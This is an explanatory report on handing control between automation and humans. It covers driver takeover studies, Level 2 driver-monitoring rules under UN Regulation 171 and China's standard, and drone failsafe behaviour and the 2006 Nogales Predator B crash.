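Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, because researchers cannot ethically put distracted volunteers in front of real obstacles. Simulators also let researchers give every volunteer the same emergency. Results from different simulator studies agree fairly well. Soares and colleagues collected 150 average takeover times from 36 simulator studies, and three quarters of them were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds.

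But similar results across simulators do not show that the simulators match real driving. Many participants are also young and healthy. The 41 people in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) came from a local university and had an average age of 23, and those in the hearing study were students who received course credit.

Participants in takeover experiments spend little time being driven before they have to act. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automated mode had started, whereas a commuter might have been reading for half an hour. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after a longer period of automated driving.

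Participants also expect to take over. After a training session, each person in the hearing study received 18 requests in three 15-minute drives. In the meta-analysis, the second takeover was one second faster than the first. An owner who last received a request three months ago may respond more like a first-time participant, so the first takeover in an experiment is probably the most realistic.

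These differences suggest that real drivers will be slower. However, participants may hurry less in a simulator than they would in front of a real lorry, because they can't get hurt. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies may show the correct direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong. The finding that holding a phone slows people down is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 1.33 seconds.

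Experiment design affects takeover results at least as much as simulator quality does. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave people no other task. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator quality made no significant difference once they accounted for other conditions. The simplicity of the experiments may therefore explain the better results. Crash rates ranged from 0 to 60 percent in the eight papers that reported them, so the rate from one scenario cannot be used to estimate the rate in ordinary driving.

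### Takeovers on real roads

Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. However, these were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter who is writing an email would take over.

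Recordings of everyday driving better represent ordinary users, but so far they mostly show a different kind of takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines Level 2 cars, in which drivers often take control without any request. The study therefore measures from the moment the car logged that the assistance had switched off. This shows how people brake and accelerate once they have control, but not how long they would need to stop another activity, such as reading, and take over.

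In the Gothenburg road study, two drivers mistook a takeover request for a reminder to hold the wheel. These were the study's most important failures, but an average takeover time would have left them out. Both drivers noticed the request and moved their hands promptly, so a louder signal or a few more seconds might not have helped them.

Cars already on the road could supply better evidence. Anonymised data from the recorders that Regulation 157 requires could show how many owners need more than six or ten seconds to take over, and how many never respond. The data could also show whether people get faster with practice or start to ignore requests after a year of false alarms.

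## Driver assistance that needs constant supervision

Level 2 is a harder interface problem than Level 3, although the software does less of the driving. A Level 2 car can make a mistake without giving any signal, so the driver has to spot it herself, unlike the two Gothenburg drivers, who received a takeover request but misread it. The display has to help keep her ready for hours for an event that may not happen that month, whereas a Level 3 display has to get one urgent message across.

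### Waiting for the car to brake

Suppose the commuter is using the Highway Assistant at 130 km/h and a lorry is stopped in her lane. To stop at a comfortable 4 m/s², the car has to start braking 163 m before the lorry. If she brakes hard herself, at 8 m/s², she needs 82 m. The car covers the 81 m between these two points in about 2.3 seconds. In that time she has to notice that the car isn't braking, conclude that it won't, and press the pedal. If moving her foot and building up brake pressure take one second, she has 1.3 seconds to notice and decide.

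The one second and the braking rates are assumptions, but the difficulty doesn't depend on their exact values. When driving manually, she would brake as soon as she recognised the lorry. With assistance on, she has a reason to wait, because the car usually brakes by itself. She could brake early every time, but then the system would be of little use to her.

In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers supervised a very reliable assistance system until it failed to respond to an obstacle, and some crashed while watching the road. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, quotes an explanation from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. According to the IIHS, drivers who trust the system too much may see a dangerous situation developing and still not intervene, because they believe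 the system can handle it. The IIHS cites Victor's study for systems that require hands on the wheel, and a 2022 study by Schneider and colleagues for hands-free ones.

Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), also discusses a study that found no dangerous over-trust among users of Tesla's Autopilot. The study's suggested explanation was that Autopilot made mistakes often enough to keep users alert. If so, people supervise best when the system fails regularly, which no regulator could require. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems, also acknowledges in its introduction that the better a system is, the more likely a driver is to trust it and supervise it less over time.

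### What a car can tell about its driver

A car has no direct measure of supervision, so it relies on physical signs.

| Signal | How the car gets it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A sensor in the steering system registers small forces on the wheel | Something is pulling on the wheel | Whether it is a hand; a light grip on a straight road may not register |
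| Hand contact | Sensors in the rim register touch | A hand is probably on the wheel | Whether the driver is looking at the road |
| Head posture | A camera follows her face | She is facing the road | Where her eyes are pointing |
| Gaze | A camera follows her eyes | She is looking towards the road | Whether she has understood the scene and will act |

Torque sensing is the weakest of these, since a weight on the wheel can imitate a hand and an attentive driver can fail the test by holding the wheel too gently. Gaze tracking comes closest to measuring attention, but a driver who watches the lorry and waits for the car to brake would pass every test in the table. UNECE states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere.

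Methods for judging these systems are still fairly new. The IIHS published *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* in March 2024, and most of the systems in its first round of ratings scored "poor". ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles* (2025) describes existing driver monitoring at Level 2 and discusses how to check whether a car's interventions work. That check matters more than the accuracy of the sensor, because even a camera that detects every glance at a phone can achieve little if the driver has learned to look up just long enough to silence the warning.

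### The warnings in Regulation 171

Regulation 171, which has applied since September 2024, requires a supervising driver because it demands less of the car than the Level 3 rules do. The car must "aim" to avoid or soften a collision that it detects. UNECE uses "aim" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. Manufacturers must also list any operating limits that the car cannot detect, and convince the approval authority that the car's inability to detect them does not make the system unsafe. The driver may therefore cross some of those limits without warning.

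In return, the car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The original version sets the following limits, which apply above 10 km/h. Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip stages.

| Latest time since the driver... | ...looked away | ...let go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that she is watching the road |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
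| Instruction to take control immediately | 13 s | None specified |
| The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 m (five seconds) before it has to warn a distracted driver to look up, and 650 m before it has to begin to stop. These delays are more serious than similar ones at Level 3, where the software is responsible for the driving in the meantime. Mütze points out that five seconds is two and a half times as long as the distraction usually considered safe.

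A lane-keeping error can take a car out of its lane before the system warns a driver who has looked away. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the software misreads the markings and the car drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s, it reaches the edge of the lane in two seconds. A driver who had just looked down at her phone when the drift began would get no warning to watch the road until three seconds after the car reached the edge.

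Short glances are another problem, because the car may count the driver as attentive again once her eyes have been on the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. If that were the only rule, she could repeatedly look at her phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever getting a warning, and her eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but it sets no figure, so two approved cars may treat the same driver quite differently.

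The instrument panel does not count as somewhere the driver needs to look, so she cannot pass the camera's attention check by staring at the speedometer. Studying the mode display therefore also counts as looking away. Five seconds should be plenty to read an icon but may not be enough to work out an unfamiliar message, which is another reason to put important information near the driver's view of the road.

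Manufacturers must also have a way to lock a driver out of the assistance for persistently ignoring the warnings. At a minimum, the lockout must apply once the car has begun to stop itself more than once in a trip, and it lasts until the next engine start. This is lenient, because a driver could sleep through every warning until the car first starts to stop, then switch the assistance back on.

If the driver brakes harder than the car is braking, the car must stop controlling its speed until she deliberately restores that control, but it may keep steering. If it does, the car still follows its lane and feels much as it did before, but it no longer slows for the traffic ahead. UNECE requires the car to show whether a system or feature is active or on standby, and here the driver needs to notice that the speed control has changed but the steering has not.

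### Crashes under supervision

Mütze quotes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on two crashes that show how supervision fails on the road. At Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla into the wedge of paved surface between a motorway and an exit lane. The driver did not respond, and the NTSB blamed overreliance on the system and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. At Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a lorry driver failed to give way to a Tesla, whose driver was relying on the automation and did not react. An attentive driver might have prevented either crash, whether the danger came from the system or from another road user.

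Supervision can fail even when a person is employed to do it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator sat at the wheel to monitor it. The car was a prototype automated driving system, not a Level 2 product, but the operator had the same duty as a Level 2 driver. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for not doing enough to counter the complacency that comes with monitoring automation.

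In the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 on a Chinese expressway in March 2025, by contrast, the driver did react. According to Xiaomi, the car was in its navigation-assisted mode when it detected an obstacle at roadworks and warned the driver, who took over but hit a barrier within seconds. Even a quick response can't prevent a crash if the warning comes too late for any manoeuvre. UNECE requires "appropriate lead time" when a car detects that it is approaching one of its limits, but does not specify how many seconds that means.

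American regulators have treated weak driver monitoring as a defect in the car. In December 2023 Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The recall established the principle that a manufacturer can be at fault for making inattention easy, even if the manual tells the driver to pay attention.

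Crashes like these cannot show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looked up in time. Studies of everyday driving give a better idea. Mütze reports that Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that drivers with experience of assistance systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. The first result may partly reflect when drivers choose to use the system, since a driver who wants to answer a message may wait for an easy stretch of road and switch on the assistance there. The increase over time that Reagan and colleagues found is harder to explain in that way.

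Research by the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The effect is hard to measure because cars with Level 2 systems usually also have automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes, and because drivers mostly use Level 2 on motorways, where crashes are rarer. A simple comparison between cars with and without Level 2 would therefore tend to overstate its safety benefit.

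### Taking hands off, and letting the car decide

The original Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and it let the car change lanes only after the driver had started or confirmed the manoeuvre. The UN forum has since adopted a first series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), these let cars skip the hands-on warnings under certain conditions and start manoeuvres themselves. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that by November 2025 BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly anywhere, to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. The EU had already granted Ford and BMW exemptions to sell such systems, according to Mütze.

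A second series followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) summarises what it permits. On motorways, a car may overtake without asking the driver, whose hands can be off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, the car may also start manoeuvres itself, but the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. In both cases, the car checks that the driver is looking ahead.

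Letting the car start manoeuvres changes what happens when the driver isn't paying attention. A car that needs her approval to change lanes stays where it is if she doesn't respond, but one that may act unless she objects goes ahead. The original text reserved most of its provisions on such manoeuvres for later, but it said that the car should announce them at least three seconds in advance where possible. In those three seconds, the driver would have to notice the message, check the mirror and judge the speed of any car behind her.

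The next dispute concerns roads that resemble motorways but don't meet the regulation's definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that the forum received a proposal in April 2026 to let cars withhold hands-on warnings on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's expert objected that the concept did not fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's asked what it would do for safety. The working party amended the document and sent it on for a vote in November. A driver could hardly tell from behind the wheel whether a road was "highway-like", so she would depend on the display, as in the Arcfox in Beijing.

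### China's mandatory standard

China's own standard, GB 47955-2026, will apply from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that keep a single lane, systems that can change lanes, and navigation-assisted systems that follow a route, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). More than 30 percent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have navigation-assisted systems, according to ministry figures in Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). Li's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (2025) reported that one aim of the rules was to stop companies from blurring the distinction between assistance and automation with phrases such as "zero takeover".

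The detailed figures come from a consultation draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025). The ministry produced another draft in April 2026, so the final figures may differ. The limits for the early warnings match those of the original Regulation 171, but some limits for the later stages are looser. A navigation-assisted car may wait up to 23 seconds after the driver looks away before it begins to stop, five seconds longer than under the UN text. The two basic types do not have to stop the car, but they must continue their strongest warning for at least ten seconds.

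The draft also differs from the original UN text on what happens after the driver brakes. If braking has reduced the speed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds, the draft lets the car resume control by itself and accelerate back to its set speed. The original UN text requires the car to wait for a separate action by the driver. A driver who brakes lightly after seeing a child near the kerb might find that a Chinese car speeds up again when she lifts her foot, while a European one coasts. Drivers used to one rule could be surprised by the other.

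China's draft rules are stricter about what the car must handle by itself. In track tests at its highest set speed, a navigation-assisted car must avoid an overturned vehicle lying across its lane and, after slowing for roadworks signs, a row of traffic cones that closes the road. It must also either avoid a cardboard box half a metre wide or slow enough to make the impact safe. If the system works at night, it has to repeat these tests in the dark. Such tests reduce the number of errors a driver has to catch, which is probably more reliable than reminding her to catch them. But the draft requires only one run of each test, so a system that fails one time in five would have an 80 percent chance of passing each one.

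The monitoring test has a similar weakness. At least three adults take their hands off the wheel while looking ahead, and none may wear glasses, a hat or a mask, or have noticeable facial hair. These restrictions make the results easy to compare between cars, but the test gives little assurance that monitoring works for drivers with beards or sunglasses.

Under the April draft, drivers who stop supervising can also be locked out of the system. According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), the car must keep the system from restarting for a set period if it has begun an emergency stop because the driver was disengaged, or if the driver has taken their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road more often than the standard allows. A single emergency stop is enough for a lockout, whereas the UN minimum requires one only after more than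 one emergency stop.

### The case against hands-free assistance

Mütze, writing for the ETSC, argues that regulators keep adding safeguards to make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones. They accept a system that cannot handle every situation because the driver is responsible. The driver therefore has to supervise it, which people do badly over long periods. So a camera watches the driver, but it cannot tell whether the driver is thinking about the road. Mütze asks whether it makes sense to keep the driver responsible at all, since Level 3 systems that take over the responsibility were already on sale when he wrote. He wants European governments to concentrate on safe automated driving instead.

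He also considers the arrangement unfair. To an ordinary driver, a hands-free Level 2 car that changes lanes by itself looks almost the same as a Level 3 car, and the main difference is the role the rules give her. She has to do a difficult monitoring job without training, and she is responsible for a manoeuvre she did not choose. Because the safety benefits are unproven, the ETSC wants European governments to apply the precautionary principle and ban both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. It makes an exception for emergencies, such as when the car steers to the hard shoulder because the driver has collapsed.

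ETSC also complains that the EU has no central agency to collect crash reports, investigate crashes and order recalls. In the United States, manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls. The UN forum has taken a small step in this direction by adding guidance on how national authorities can share information about incidents and remedies through a common database, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, authorities can share only what they know, and the guidance does not create an independent investigator.

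### The case for allowing it

According to the introduction to Regulation 171, Level 2 systems can make driving more comfortable and reduce the driver's workload by steadying the car. UNECE wanted minimum requirements because manufacturers were already selling more capable versions than the older rules covered. These requirements include camera monitoring, tests on tracks and public roads, and checks by the manufacturer on how the systems perform after sale. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped develop the regulation and welcomed it as an improvement in safety. A common rule also saves manufacturers from repeating tests in every country.

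One argument for hands-free driving is that a camera aimed at the driver's eyes provides better evidence of attention than a sensor in the wheel. The original regulation partly reflected this by allowing a longer delay before the hands-on warning if the driver was watching the road. Victor's experiments also weaken the case for requiring hands on the wheel, because holding it did not prevent those crashes. Holding the wheel would not help the commuter with the stationary lorry either, because the outcome depends on when she decides to brake.

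Keeping hands on the wheel helps when the car drifts out of its lane. If the car is two seconds from the edge, a driver with her hands in her lap loses a good part of that time moving them to the wheel. A driver already holding the wheel may also feel it turn the wrong way before she sees the car move. These benefits are modest, but hands-free driving offers only comfort in return, and the new rules allow it at motorway speeds.

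Level 3, the ETSC's preferred alternative, has become harder to buy since Mütze wrote in 2024, because BMW and Mercedes-Benz have paused it. A ban on hands-free Level 2 would therefore leave most drivers with hands-on assistance for now, rather than a car that takes responsibility. Hands-on assistance might still be safer than hands-free Level 2, though nobody has shown this on the road.

The lack of data came up when the UN working party discussed the second series of amendments in January 2026. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group replied, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not answer the question. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about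 the text because longer hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automation. The working party adopted the amendments at the same session, and its chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

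## Flight modes, lost links and control transfer in drones

Drone pilots are not on board, so they cannot feel the aircraft move. A driver who misses a dashboard message may still notice the car drifting towards the next lane, but drone pilots get most of their information about the aircraft from a screen, which receives its data over a radio link that can fail.

### What reaches the pilot

The screen usually shows a mode label, a map, the battery charge, and the quality of the radio link and satellite positioning. The mode label rarely includes the settings behind the mode, such as the height at which the drone will fly home. The map marks the drone's estimated position, so the marker is misplaced if the estimate is wrong. A 30 percent charge is ample when the drone is above the landing spot but may be too little to fly back from three kilometres away.

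Lights on the aircraft help mainly before take-off. Erle Robotics' *Return to launch (RTL)*, an older manual for a small drone, tells users to wait until a blue light stops blinking, which shows that the receiver has locked on to the satellites. Sounds can inform a pilot who is watching the sky, if she can tell them apart.

When data stop arriving from a drone, the last values may stay on the screen. If the drone was flying steadily, the frozen display looks much as it would if the data were still arriving. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), written after the crash of a large American drone, noted that a pilot might detect a frozen console only because some figures were updating less often than expected. A counter showing the age of the latest data would make a frozen display much easier to notice.

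### One flight, two failures

PX4 is open-source software that flies many kinds of drone. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes *failsafes*, the automatic responses to problems such as a weak battery or a lost link. Suppose a pilot is inspecting a factory chimney with a four-rotor drone that she has set to return home if it loses the link to her controller. The drone loses satellite positioning for a while, regains it, and then loses the link.

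| Event | What the drone does | What the sticks do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight in Position mode | Holds its place and height | Move the drone; when she lets go, it stops |
| The position estimate fails | Switches to Altitude mode | Move the drone; when she lets go, it keeps its height but drifts with the wind |
| Positioning is back, then the controller's signal drops | Flies on as if the sticks were still where she last held them | Nothing |
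| A short timeout runs out | Hovers in Hold mode for a set delay | Nothing, even if the signal returns |
| The delay runs out | Climbs, flies home and lands | If the signal is back, return control to her, unless the failsafe prevents it |

The second row is the dangerous one for a pilot flying close to a chimney, because the mode changes without her pressing anything and letting go of the sticks no longer stops the aircraft. At a drift of 4 m/s, it covers 12 m in three seconds, roughly the time people in takeover experiments needed for their first input. No software can hold a position it cannot measure, so the mode change is unavoidable, and the display has to prompt her to steer at once.

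The timeout in the fourth row has to be short because the drone is still following an old command, as the third row shows. At 10 m/s, it travels 5 m during a half-second timeout. The delay that follows can be longer because the drone is hovering, and it gives the pilot time to notice and override the failsafe. She has to switch modes to do this, because moving the sticks has no effect during this hold. When she selects a return herself, however, moving the sticks normally puts the drone back into Position mode, according to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*. A pilot who has practised taking over with the sticks may therefore find that they do nothing in the first few seconds of a real emergency.

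If both failures happen together, the drone cannot return home as it would on most flights after losing the signal, because returning requires a valid global position and a home position. Instead, it tries to land where it is, which requires at least a local estimate of its movement. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends, drifting with the wind. When several failsafes apply, PX4 takes the most severe action, so a drone set to return after one kind of link loss and to land after another will land if both links fail.

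One optional PX4 setting removes the alarm. If the controller's signal fails during manual flight, the drone enters Hold as though the pilot had selected it, and the display shows no failsafe warning. The setting is meant for operations where such a switch is expected, such as flying several drones from one ground station, and it spares the operator needless alarms. But the display then shows the same label whether the pilot selected Hold and her sticks still work, or the signal failed and they don't. Heymann and Degani would want the operator to be able to tell these two situations apart.

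The battery failsafe has a similar gap. Suppose the battery lasts 25 minutes and the drone turns for home at 15 percent, which leaves 225 seconds. From 3 km away at 10 m/s, the flight takes 300 seconds, not counting any climb or landing. PX4 therefore offers a second safeguard that compares the time needed to get home with the flying time left. This safeguard never acts and gives no warning if the software has no estimate of the flying time left. That can happen with an ordinary battery if nobody has entered its capacity, which is unset by default.

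### Going home to the wrong place

Pilots probably find flying home the most reassuring failsafe, but it depends partly on the return altitude, a setting that is easy to forget. A drone running PX4 flies home at or above this height, by the shortest route that avoids any forbidden areas in its flight plan. The height is meant to clear every expected obstacle, so the drone could still hit one that whoever chose the height did not anticipate. According to *RTL Mode*, the default in ArduPilot, another widely used open-source system, is 15 m, which is lower than many trees.

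Hills make the error harder to spot, because the drone may measure the 15 m return height from its home point rather than from the ground below it. Suppose a pilot takes off in a valley and flies low around the end of a ridge that rises 40 m above her. The ridge blocks the radio signal and also lies on the straight path home. The drone climbs to 15 m above its take-off point, turns for home and hits the slope 25 m below the crest. ArduPilot can measure the height from the terrain, which helps with ridges but not with trees or cranes. Setting a very large return height isn't a safe solution either, because a drone that loses its link under a bridge would climb into the deck.

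The other setting is the home point. SPH Engineering's *Home Location*, a manual for mission-planning software, explains that an ArduPilot drone returns to where the pilot armed it (switched on its motors for flight). If she armed it on a boat moving at 2 m/s, ten minutes later the home point is 1,200 m behind her, in open water. ArduPilot lets the pilot move the home point during the flight, but she has to remember to do it. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)* warns pilots to wait for satellite lock before arming, because modes that rely on positioning may otherwise not work properly.

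In each of these cases the label reads "return", the pilot knows what that means, and the drone does what its manual describes. The pilot would have perfect mode awareness in the narrow sense, but would still not know two numbers. A better display would show the planned route home on the map, with its height above the ground, both before take-off and after the link has failed. It could not show very recent obstacles, such as a crane put up last week.

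### The crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Arizona-Mexico border for US Customs and Border Protection. It had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a ground station at an army airfield, next to a border agent who operated the camera.

Their two consoles looked almost identical, and either could fly the aircraft. Each had a *condition lever*. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the camera operator normally left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

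Shortly after 03:00 the pilot's data froze, so he decided to fly from the camera operator's console. The checklist called for a pilot in both seats and for the crew to match the levers before the transfer. He skipped both steps and later said he was in a hurry. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs what followed from recorded data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
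| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The condition lever there is in the position that shuts off the fuel |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a display |
| 03:33:15 | The picture from the aircraft's camera disappears |
| 03:35:03 | All data from the aircraft stop |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. Engine data normally appeared on the upper screen of the flying console and turned red when something was wrong. The second console's upper screen did not show this data because the camera operator did not need it. A lower screen did show the engine failure, but among several other warnings in no order of urgency. An alarm also sounded, but its tone was the same for every fault, and the technician in the room thought it meant that the satellite link had been lost.

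The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had also frozen. The National Transportation Safety Board judged that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, the crew shut down the ground transmitter to make the aircraft follow its lost-link procedure. They expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course. This was a sensible response to two frozen consoles, but the aircraft could not climb without an engine and glided below the reach of the radio signal. To save its battery, it had also switched off the satellite link and the transponder that showed controllers its height. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

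The lost-link procedure had a second problem. During set-up, another pilot had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody changed it when the aircraft moved on to its patrol area. If an aircraft was already above its lost-link altitude when it lost the link, it skipped the initial climb and headed for a waypoint at the lower height. So even with a healthy engine, this one would have descended towards 9,000 feet, well below the block between 14,000 and 16,000 feet that the authorities had reserved for it. At the 03:00 changeover briefing, the pilot learned that nothing about the flight had changed, which was true but gave him no reason to check the setting.

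### Matching the controls before a transfer

The Safety Board named as probable causes the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor, who was supposed to be in the room. The instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot phoned him. But the board's first recommendation was to change the aircraft system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident. An earlier incident supported this recommendation. In July 2004 the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched positions in the same way, though that crew managed to restart it.

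After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers disagreed. Investigators could not judge the result, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. The general rule is simple to write down. For every control,

position on the receiving console = setting now in force on the aircraft

Before transferring control, the computer should compare the new console's lever positions with what the aircraft itself reports, such as whether its fuel valve is open, rather than with the old console, which has just frozen. If the computer refuses the transfer, the console should tell the pilot which lever doesn't match, because he may be in a hurry. Alternatively, the computer could accept the transfer but keep the old setting until the pilot moves the new lever to match it, so that he isn't locked out when he most needs control.

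With either remedy, one lever would still have two functions, like the knob at Strasbourg that set either an angle or a vertical speed. Separate controls would remove that problem but make the console less interchangeable. Cars largely avoid it because the steering wheel normally turns with the automated steering, so it is already in the right position when the driver takes hold. UN Regulation 157 accordingly requires a check that the driver is ready, while the handover at Nogales also required someone to check the positions of the controls.

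### How much of this is human error

The Air Force blamed pilot error for another loss that summer. According to its *Predator accident report released*, a contractor training at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada on 3 August 2006 meant to retract the landing gear of an MQ-1 Predator but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The damage came to more than $1.4 million. Three months later, a Customs and Border Protection Predator B ran off the side of a runway after its console froze and a fault in the camera interface then altered the view the pilot was steering by.

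How many accidents count as human error depends on how far back an analyst traces the causes. The Creech accident can be described as pilot error, but designers also chose to include a switch that could stop the engine in flight. The Nogales accident can also be described as pilot error, but the log recorded 16 frozen screens in less than five months, and staff had come to treat restarting the system as routine.

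In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), FAA researcher Kevin Williams looked for patterns in accidents involving US Army, Navy and Air Force drones. Human factors played a part in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures were a more common cause. Williams found that the systems differed so much that each produced its own kinds of accident. He thought an analysis of the interfaces and procedures could have predicted many of these accidents.

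That range is more useful than an average because a threefold difference between aircraft suggests that human error does not come mainly from human nature, although missions, training and reporting also differed. The figures are more than twenty years old and come from military drones, many of which needed far more hand-flying than a modern camera drone. They cannot show how often today's civilian pilots misread a mode.

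### More time, but nowhere to stop

Height can give a drone crew more time to respond than a driver has on a motorway. The Predator B at Nogales stayed in the air for about 17 minutes after its fuel was cut off, while Regulation 157 normally guarantees a driver ten seconds to take over. However, the crew could use only the first two minutes, because they then lost the link. Small drones leave much less time. PX4's kill switch stops all the motors, which restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds, but a drone that starts falling from 50 m hits the ground in a little over three.

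If nobody takes over, a car can stop and stay stopped, but a drone can hold its position as a fallback only for a limited time. A four-rotor drone uses its battery while it hovers, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep circling. The Predator B's lost-link procedure had no safe ending. If the crew never recovered the link, the aircraft would fly round its loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The contractor had chosen that route with an internet satellite map whose images could be up to three years old, and nobody had used any other method to confirm that it avoided populated areas.

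The people in that house had no display, no warning and no part in the decision. The air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to follow the course it had flown on earlier occasions when it lost its link. The pilot did not tell them which course applied this time, and they closed the airspace beneath it as a precaution. A person who misunderstands a car's mode is usually at risk along with pedestrians and other drivers, but a drone pilot who makes the same mistake is in no physical danger. A drone's behavior therefore has to be predictable to controllers, other pilots and people on the ground as well as to its own pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended training pilots in what the aircraft would do after losing its link and going through the procedures face to face with controllers.

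### What the civil rules require

The current American rules, known as Part 107, deal with much of this by keeping the drone in view. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones may not fly beyond visual line of sight without an individual waiver, so the pilot or a chain of observers must watch the drone throughout the flight. They can still see it if the link fails and the display freezes, although it can be hard to judge from a distance whether a small drone is drifting.

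Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond that range. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, without making the contents public. By law, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way on 3 December.

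The proposal would require drones to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Fixed sites should make a stale home point less likely. A more contentious provision would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The pilot of a light aircraft would then need to spot a small drone by eye and keep clear of it, with nothing in the cockpit to show what it was about to do. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Ryan notes.

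The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 regulates the product more directly. Most classes of drone for everyday use must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or to end the flight with less risk to others. They must also warn the pilot of a low battery early enough to land. Either returning home or landing on the spot can satisfy the lost-link requirement, so a pilot who changes brands still has to find out which one the new drone does.

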